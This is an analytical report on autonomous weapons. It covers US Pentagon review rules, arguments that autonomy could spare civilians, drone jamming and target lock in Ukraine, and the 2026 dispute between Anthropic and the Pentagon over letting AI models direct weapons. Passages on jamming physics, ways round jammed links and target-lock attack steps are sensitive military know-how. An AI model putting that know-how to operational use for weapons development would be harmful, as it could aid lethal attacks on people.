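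Some of its other provisions make the phrase more specific. The weapon has to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone cut off by jamming cannot get input, so it would have to break off once it reached those limits. Operators need controls they can readily understand, clear information about what the system is doing, and a procedure for switching its functions on and off. Testers have to try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the directive sets no maximum search area or flight time, so senior officials could let a weapon search a province for a day if they thought that appropriate.

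Senior US defense officials review most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the armed forces can field it, the weapon needs a second round of approvals, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At both stages, the reviewers must confirm that lawyers have examined the weapon. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new approvals.

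Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that has target lock but no area-search mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some electronic jammers.

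A drone with an area-search mode would need the senior review, even if it also has target lock. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

An autonomous weapon that selects people could not use the exemptions for defensive weapons, but the directive doesn't forbid it. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Supporters can argue that this is a strength, because reviewers can judge each weapon by its design and intended use. However, outsiders can't easily assess the review process. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through it. Just Security knew of neither reports that the United States had deployed an offensive autonomous weapon nor an official statement ruling it out. Public information therefore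 doesn't show whether reviewers have ever rejected such a weapon.

The Pentagon does not appear to have changed the directive in 2025, since DefenseScoop (2026) still gave 2023 as the year of its latest revision. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. The memorandum also requires an annual review. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

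The content of the update is uncertain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for systems that are reliable, controllable and lawful, but also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment. It provides for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days left enough time to study the risks. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident that made the United States lose access to foreign bases.

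Military thinking is also moving towards more autonomy. The targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true today, but the department could change this without asking any other government. The law of armed conflict would still apply, but most of the safeguards in Directive 3000.09 are American policy, and the next version could weaken them.

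### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

Some opponents of a treaty go further and argue that restricting autonomous weapons could cost civilian lives. Russia told the September meeting that these weapons could significantly reduce harm, but offered no figures. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the argument most fully in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), which says that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until a target's identity is clear. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

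Arkin argued that a robot only has to behave better than human soldiers, whose record is poor, not perfectly. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq that Arkin cites, about one in ten reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned strike against rules drawn from the law and block any that broke them. Arkin has also supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they meet the standard, which makes the argument less useful to governments that want to field them now.

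To show that an autonomous weapon spares civilians, its supporters would have to compare it with what an army would otherwise use. For an area-search drone, the alternative is often a drone whose pilot marks the target and lets target lock steer the last stretch, rather than a frightened soldier with a rifle. Supporters would need to test both drones amid smoke, decoys, civilian traffic and people trying to surrender, then check combat records to see whether the results held up against a real enemy.

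The number of strikes matters too. Suppose that 4 in every 100 strikes by piloted drones harm civilians, and that autonomous drones cut this to 2. If the army makes three times as many strikes because the new drones are cheaper and need fewer pilots, the number that harm civilians still rises by half. Extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives in other ways, but that would need separate evidence.

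Arkin's case also depends on the software recognising when to hold fire. Waiting longer does not help a robot that cannot tell a surrendering soldier from one about to shoot. Freedom from anger has a drawback as well, since a soldier may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, while a robot would do so only if someone had programmed it to. Armies have so far used autonomous weapons mostly where there are few civilians, but the humanitarian benefit would be greatest in towns, where recognising when to hold fire is hardest.

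The United States made a broader version of the argument in a 2018 working paper for the expert group. The paper described five ways autonomy could help civilians: munitions that destroy or disable themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better estimates of a strike's effects, automated selection and engagement of targets, and less need for troops to fire quickly in self-defence. Only the automated selection and engagement of targets requires an autonomous weapon. An army could use the other four while a person chooses each target, so a treaty on autonomous weapons need not affect them.

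The argument is therefore a weak reason to reject limits today, but a better reason not to make every limit permanent. If trials showed that a weapon harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives, a treaty that still banned it would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds. Drafters could provide for regular reviews of the limits. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably resist such reviews, since those who argue from dignity would object to these weapons however well they performed.

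### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues accept that people should remain responsible for what weapons do, but propose "meaningful human command" in place of "meaningful human control". They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They expect the human role to shift from control to command as robots become more capable and soldiers have to direct more of them at once.

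The proposal builds on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's command philosophy. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result to achieve and the risk to accept, sets rules and constraints, and keeps assessing progress. Subordinates decide how to carry out the operation. A captain ordered to take a bridge so that a column can cross may find the bridge destroyed and look for a ford instead. The commander did not choose the ford, but is still accountable for the operation. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines, depending on what the machine can do and what role it plays.

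The change of model would make little practical difference for the drone searching for air-defence radars. A drone that recognises only a radio signal cannot act on the commander's wider purpose of blinding the enemy's air defences. The commander has to translate that purpose into a target type, a search area and a time limit, and must know enough about the drone and the area to choose them well. Supporters of meaningful human control ask for much the same things. Many of them do not demand micromanagement either. The Delft philosophers' account of control, for example, does not require anyone to watch the drone when it strikes.

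The two models would lead to different results if the drone had software that could interpret its orders. Suppose it finds no radar but detects a truck that appears to carry the radar's crew. A captain under mission command might attack the truck to serve the commander's purpose. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes would require a new human order before the drone moved on to another attack. A standard based on command could let the drone proceed, if the commander had allowed it that much initiative. The comparison with a captain is weakest here, because a captain has legal duties, can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial for obeying one. With a drone, all the responsibility stays with people who may not have foreseen the truck.

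Command also involves monitoring, which needs a working radio link. If jamming cuts the link, the commander cannot redirect the drone under either model, so the instructions given at launch have to be good enough for the rest of the flight.

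## Jamming and the front-line case for autonomy

In Ukraine, drones lose contact with their pilots so often that soldiers plan for it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that the signal frequently drops shortly before impact (El HuffPost, *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*). Drones are also Ukraine's main weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in September that they carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Many Ukrainian officers, officials and drone makers conclude that software on the drone has to take over when the radio link fails.

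Ukraine has reasons besides jamming to want autonomy. It has fewer soldiers than Russia, and one pilot could direct several drones if software did the flying. Pilots could also work farther from the front, where a Russian unit called Rubicon hunts them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. But jamming matters most to the dispute about human control, because it can make supervising an attack impossible, while a shortage of pilots makes it harder to supervise every one.

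### Why jamming works

A drone's radio picks up every signal on its frequency, whoever sent it. If another signal arrives much stronger than the pilot's, the drone can't decode the pilot's commands. Doubling the distance from a transmitter cuts its signal to a quarter of the strength, because the same power is spread over four times the area.

Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from a truck carrying a jammer, and the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power. The pilot is 50 times as far away, so the jammer's signal arrives 50 × 50, or 2,500, times stronger than the pilot's. When the drone was still 2 kilometres short of the truck, the jammer's signal was only about 17 times stronger. A link can therefore work for most of the flight and fail in the last seconds.

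These figures assume open air and identical antennas. A directional antenna or a radio that can pick a weak signal out of noise lets the drone get closer before it loses contact, but the jammer's advantage still grows as the drone approaches.

The drone's video travels in the opposite direction, so a jammer has to overpower it at the pilot's receiver. Satellite navigation is easier to disrupt than either link because the satellites are some 20,000 kilometres up and their signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A transmitter can also "spoof" navigation by sending false signals that make the drone miscalculate its position.

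Russian forces use two main types of jammer, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with their own generators disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block a drone's signal, so destroying Russian jammers would not solve the whole problem.

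### Ways round a jammed link

The simplest way to counter jamming is to change frequency. In 2023 Ukraine's small attack drones mostly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian army study based on 38 interviews. Newer digital radios also hop between frequencies during a flight. Russia would need many more jammers to cover such a wide range, and its coverage has gaps. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that in a 2026 trial, some new drone models flew up to 25 kilometres and hit their targets under several kinds of jamming. The drawback is that makers have to change circuit boards and radios each time the enemy catches up.

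A fibre-optic drone does not use radio. It unwinds a hair-thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video. A Ukrainian radio specialist first documented such drones on the Russian side in March 2024, and Ukraine copied them within about a week. In January 2026 the drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50. At an event that CSIS published as *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the March 2025 CSIS report, called the cable a much simpler solution than AI.

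The cable's spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive. The cable can also snag on trees, which forced Russian drones in the Kursk region to fly slowly enough for Ukrainian soldiers to shoot them down with shotguns. But the pilot has a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at any point. Within the cable's range, then, an army can hit the target despite jamming and still keep a person in control.

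Satellite links reach much farther. Ukraine's sea drones use Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, to attack ships 300 to 400 kilometres away. The Hornet, an attack drone Ukraine uses, also carries a Starlink terminal. But a sharp turn or steep dive can point its antenna away from the satellites, so the link may fail just as the drone attacks. An army that relies on Starlink also depends on a foreign company.

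Map matching replaces satellite navigation but not the pilot. Software compares the drone's camera footage of the ground with stored satellite images to work out where the drone is. Ukraine uses the method for strikes more than 50 kilometres behind the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). It can fail when the ground no longer looks like the stored images, for example after snow. It works best against fixed targets, since a truck may have driven off by the time the drone arrives. If an officer has chosen a fuel depot, a drone can fly there without any link and the choice is still the officer's, as it is with a cruise missile.

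### Target lock step by step

Target lock can deal with moving targets. CSIS described two versions in use in Ukraine: VGI-9, one of the most widely used, and a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. An attack with such a system goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by video. The screen shows how strong the interference is.
2. If the drone has to cross a jammed strip, the pilot can first set it to hold its height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
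3. The pilot searches for a target and checks it in an enlarged part of the picture.
4. The pilot flips a switch. A box appears around the target and the software takes over, with one algorithm following the target and another flying the drone.
5. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections or override the software.
6. If the link fails, the drone carries on to the target.

A person can call off the attack until the link fails, between steps 5 and 6. How long the drone then flies alone depends on where the jamming starts. One soldier Molloy interviewed gave 60 kilometres an hour as a typical speed for a small drone. At that speed, a drone that loses its link 300 metres from a truck flies on for 18 seconds with nobody able to stop it, and one that loses it right after the pilot locks on from a kilometre away flies on for a minute. CSIS puts the delay on these links at two to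 three seconds, so even if the link holds, the pilot can't stop the attack in its final moments.

Within a minute, a family's car might pull up beside the truck, or the driver might climb out with both hands raised. But nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the drone's pilot at least saw the truck moments earlier. The target lock can also slip. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered away and hit a pile of debris.

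Jamming close to the target is a weak argument for weapons that choose their own targets, because target lock can get a drone through the jamming without making it an autonomous weapon.

The case for autonomy is stronger when jamming starts before the pilot has seen a target. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line, which made it hard to keep contact with drones after launch. A drone can cross the jammed strip by holding a steady course, but the pilot needs a working link on the far side to find a target. If there is no link and the target is too far away for a cable-controlled drone, software has to search for it. An expert interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN for *Without GPS and constant communication* described this approach, in which the operator guides the drone to an area and the drone looks for the target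 itself if contact fails. A drone carrying out such an area search would be an autonomous weapon.

Official descriptions don't always make clear whether a drone uses target lock or area search. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that software on its mid-range drones recognises an air-defence launcher or radar and "automatically designates the target", Ukrainska Pravda reported. This is target lock with help in finding the target if a pilot has to confirm the choice, and area search if not.

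Operation Spiderweb raises a similar question about whether a pilot or the software selected the target. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian airbases with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country in trucks. According to Ukraine, some of the drones lost contact with their pilots and continued to their targets with the help of AI. A pilot may have already picked out a particular bomber, leaving the software only to complete the attack, or the software may have chosen among the parked aircraft after the link failed. Either way, the setting was about as favourable to autonomy as war allows, because the targets were large military aircraft parked on military bases. Even so, Russia could respond cheaply. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had put tyres and fresh paint on its planes, which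 could confuse software that had learned what they normally look like.

### How many drones it takes to hit a target

The best-known evidence that onboard guidance works comes from a March 2025 CSIS report, which put the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. At those rates, an army uses an average of 5 to 10 drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than 1.5 with it. The report also gave separate rates for ordinary missions and for the best pilots.

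| Type of mission | Success rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions with small, cheap drones | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| All strikes without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Strikes with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

These results fit CSIS's statement that an army often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But the gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. The software would multiply the success rate of a novice who hits once in ten tries by seven or eight, but it would raise the rate of an expert who hits every second time by only about half. CSIS also says that the drones reach a "reasonable radius" around the aiming point, which is often enough to disable a tank but not to destroy it.

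Bondar got the figures from interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on them. The figures did not come from a controlled trial or published combat records, and some of the people who supplied them sell the technology. Interviewees may also have compared the new drones' best missions with the old drones' average ones.

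Armies still have good financial reason to buy target lock, even if CSIS's interviewees greatly exaggerated the success rates. Small attack drones cost about $200 to $1,000, according to Bondar, and The Fourth Law's module adds $50 to $100. A $500 drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. With a $100 module and a success rate of 75%, each hit would cost $800. The module would pay for itself if it raised the success rate from 15% to just 18%.

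Only about one in 200 of the drones Ukraine built in 2024 had AI guidance software. Ukraine started buying about 10,000 AI-guided drones that year, and it built nearly 2 million drones in all.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) was much more sceptical, concluding that neither side had yet used such drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on the small drones used at the front. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away. A Ukrainian company commander said the army was concentrating on fibre-optic drones instead. The institute relied largely on press reports and combat footage, so its evidence is no more systematic than CSIS's, but it includes criticism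 from a manufacturer who had little to gain by criticising the product.

The two accounts conflict most directly on range. CSIS reported that recognition distances had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Camera quality may explain part of the difference. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that a lock often depends on how many pixels the target fills, and that good sensors are expensive. A tank a kilometre away might be recognisable with an expensive camera but appear as only a few grey dots on a cheap one.

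More recent figures come mostly from the Ukrainian government. In September 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, published the results of their first large trial of target lock under a single set of rules (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts.

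A drone that hit 20% of the time would have had about a 10% chance of passing, so the trial is good evidence that the products work, and it suggests that they had overcome some of the problems the sceptical manufacturer described in 2025. But a drone with a 60% success rate would pass about two times in three, and one with a 90% rate would almost always pass, so the trial is too small to show whether CSIS's figure of 70 to 80% is right. The ministry's account does not mention jamming, smoke or decoys, and the pilots were not under fire.

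The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number, so the number of such strikes can't be calculated from this claim.

Two other figures allow a rough check on how widely target lock had spread by 2025. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits that year. Molloy estimates that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 small drones a month, or at least 2.4 million over the year, which implies a success rate of at most about 34%. The true rate for small drones was probably lower, because reusable heavy bombers made some of the hits. If most drones had carried target lock and succeeded 70 to 80% of the time, the overall rate would have been far higher. So in 2025, either few drones had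 the software or it performed much worse in combat than CSIS's interviewees said.

Soldiers have also disputed manufacturers' claims about particular products. Early in 2026, German media quoted Ukrainian troops saying that the HX-2, an AI-guided drone from the German company Helsing, had a low hit rate and that many had crashed soon after take-off. Helsing rejected the reports and called its first results at the front "encouraging", according to DW. Neither side published figures that would settle the dispute.

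### What Ukraine allows

Ukraine's stated policy is that a person chooses the target. The defence ministry repeated this when it announced the September trial, and added that AI only makes strikes more effective. Euromaidan Press reported that Danylo Tsvok, head of the ministry's AI centre, has said Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons. According to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article in the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, the ministry's rules also prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception.

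Press reports describe this rule without quoting it. "Final stage" can't mean the last seconds of flight, because a drone on target lock may be out of contact by then, and the ministry's own trial required pilots to take their hands off the controls. The rule makes sense if it requires a person to check the target before the software takes over. It would then allow a drone to attack a truck that a pilot had marked, but not one the drone had found by itself.

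It is also unclear how binding the rule is. The same UNITED24 Media article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on using autonomous weapons. Bondar told GZERO Media in March 2025 that the government had published only a white paper without legal force, whose stated aim was not to limit military AI. She described the human in the loop partly as a safety measure, because recognition software had mistaken a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian one. Such errors give commanders a reason apart from the rule to keep a person involved, but that reason would weaken as the software improved.

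Officials are already talking with defence companies about loosening the ban, according to Tom's Hardware. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and the source for a reported 2024 test of fully autonomous drones, wants it changed. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, Small Wars Journal reported. Tsvok maintains that a person must take part in combat decisions, but told Reuters in June that autonomous systems might eventually act faster than people, according to Delo.ua's *Міноборони прогнозує зміну парадигми війни з РФ завдяки штучному інтелекту*.

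President Volodymyr Zelensky warned in autumn 2026 that AI might be making battlefield decisions alongside people by the following year, and said Ukraine therefore needed peace before the war reached that point. An association of Ukrainian arms makers replied that the trend was already under way, though most systems still leave the decision to fire to a person, RBC-Ukraine reported in *Рік до війни без людей?*.

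### Whether necessity has a limit

The argument from necessity has great moral force. Russia invaded Ukraine with a larger army, and Ukraine may save the life of each pilot it keeps out of range of Russian fire. Some proponents go further and say that a government has a duty to take its soldiers out of danger if it can, according to The Cipher Brief. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that this will always conflict with international law to some extent.

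Critics reply that this reasoning could justify any degree of autonomy, because the premise that an army must not lose sets no limit. If jamming near the target justifies target lock, then jamming along the front justifies letting the drone find its own target. A wider belt of jamming would justify a larger search area and a longer flight. Once the enemy's drones react faster than people, the same argument would justify removing the supervisor even where the link works. Russia can use the argument as well, because Ukraine jams Russian drones and Russian commanders also want to save their pilots.

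Survival is not a general excuse under the law of armed conflict. The rules already allow for military needs, and they bind a country defending itself as much as its attacker. Necessity can explain why Ukraine wants a drone that finds its own targets, but it can't make an attack lawful if the commander has no good grounds to think the drone will hit only lawful targets.

Defenders of autonomy can accept this and argue for only as much autonomy as jamming requires. That argument is more persuasive, but it justifies less autonomy than many manufacturers want. Within about 25 kilometres a cable can often replace the radio link, and target lock works wherever the pilot can see the target before the link fails. That leaves moving targets farther away, where a cable doesn't reach and radio and satellite links fail. Ukraine's mid-range drones do hunt Russian supplies at such distances, but many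 of their targets are trucks on roads behind the front, and the ICRC objects to autonomous attacks on trucks in particular because civilians drive them too.

Michael Carey, who heads an American group that works on rules for AI, thinks the demand for a person to approve each attack is "effectively dead". In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Carey argues that such approval requires a link, time to decide and an attentive operator, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Carey would move the human decision to before launch, when commanders would divide the map into cells, rate the danger to civilians in each, and set how much a drone may do there and until when. The drone would store these limits and could apply them without a link, using its clock and its own estimate of its position. After the time limit, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

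Carey's proposal is a better response to the critics than an appeal to necessity, because its limits don't loosen when the jamming gets worse. Those limits resemble the ones on area and time that the ICRC wants in a treaty, although Carey arrives at them while arguing for autonomy. But the ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present, while Carey would let a drone with a high enough safety rating choose targets even in a cell that contains a hospital.

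Carey concedes that the hard part is drawing the cells correctly and keeping them correct as the battle moves. Jamming adds to the difficulty, because nobody can update a drone that has lost its link. If a family returned to a farmhouse in a cell that the commander had marked as empty, they would be in danger until the drone left the cell or its time ran out.

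## What AI companies will let their models do in weapons

Some AI companies argue that today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are too unreliable to direct weapons without people, but that later models might be good enough. These companies want neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor free use of their products in them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, is the best-known advocate of this view. In 2026 the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defence work after it insisted on writing that view into its contract, and the two sides were still in court in November.

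### Anthropic's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), he called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he said frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons today, and that supplying them for that use would endanger American troops and civilians. He also wrote that without proper oversight, such weapons can't match the judgement of professional soldiers, and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet. The Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's offer to help make the models more reliable.

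Anthropic also refuses to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which Amodei considers incompatible with democratic values. Better models would only make such surveillance more effective, but they should weaken the company's objection to autonomous weapons. In his statement, Amodei does not give an acceptable error rate or name anyone to measure it, so neither the Pentagon nor treaty supporters can tell when Anthropic would change its mind about autonomous weapons.

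### Why the Pentagon refused

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. His main reason was that elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces fight, and he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations.

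Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also raised a practical concern. He stated that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Officers under attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

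Michael gave CNBC a further reason in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said many Pentagon suppliers develop weapons, and Anthropic's terms stop them from using Claude for that work. The company's public terms do prohibit designing weapons, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), but Anthropic can agree on different terms with government customers.

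Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then can't be sure what they may do with it.

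### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use were looser than those for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction, and the company agreed to drop all except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

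On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

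Anthropic continued to refuse. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude and meanwhile used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran, according to CNBC. By September it was about to move the last of its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

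### OpenAI's clause on human control

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The restriction in the contract is narrower. The military may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

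The clause therefore prohibits only what another rule already prohibits. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows area-search drones if senior officials approve them, so the clause might not stop an OpenAI model from directing one.

OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its directive. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The wording does look weak on this point, because the contract cites the January 2023 version of the directive for testing but refers to law and policy without a date in the sentence on human control. The missing date has mattered more since June, when the White House ordered a new version of the directive.

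OpenAI also relies on a technical barrier. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and a jammed drone can't reach a data centre. But a cloud model could still choose a target before launch, or while the radio link works. OpenAI would depend on the monitoring software it runs alongside the model, and on its staff with security clearance, to catch that. Anthropic had no comparable way to see what the military did with Claude.

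### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the first in March. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the second, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

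Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on three grounds, each sufficient by itself according to the law firm Jones Walker. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, citing Hegseth's complaint about a "master class in arrogance" and a Pentagon memo that objected to Anthropic's conduct in the press. She also held that the government had denied the company the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires, and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits and said it was free to choose another supplier.

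On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute is broader because it covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority also held that the Pentagon's need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's side only after it had acted.

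The judges could differ on the statutes without contradicting each other, but they drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same history. Katsas reasoned that the contract dispute must have caused the break, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating through years of public advocacy by Anthropic. Lin thought the continued negotiations showed that officials were willing to make a deal after publicly punishing the company, and that they hardly saw it as a saboteur.

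Lin stressed that Anthropic can't alter Claude once the military has it, while Katsas was concerned with training, where Anthropic does shape what the model will refuse. At the hearing in May, Katsas said AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon tests every new version before using it, but tests could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances.

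Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, in keeping with the words around it. She warned that the government could otherwise blacklist any contractor for enforcing a restriction that officials disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Neither ruling decided whether a frontier model could direct a weapon safely.

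### What the companies' terms allow

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. Two months later Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in its contracts. Google's terms are known only from press reports. The Jerusalem Post published the reported wording, which Reuters could not verify.

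| Company | Limit on autonomous weapons | Means of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No "lethal autonomous warfare", under its last military terms | Contract only; the Pentagon now excludes the company |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | Cloud-only supply, its own monitoring, cleared staff, right to end the contract |
| Google (reported) | Not for use in them "without appropriate human oversight and control" | No right to veto lawful operations; must help adjust safety settings on request |
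| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX | Contract limits undisclosed as of July 2026 | Unknown |

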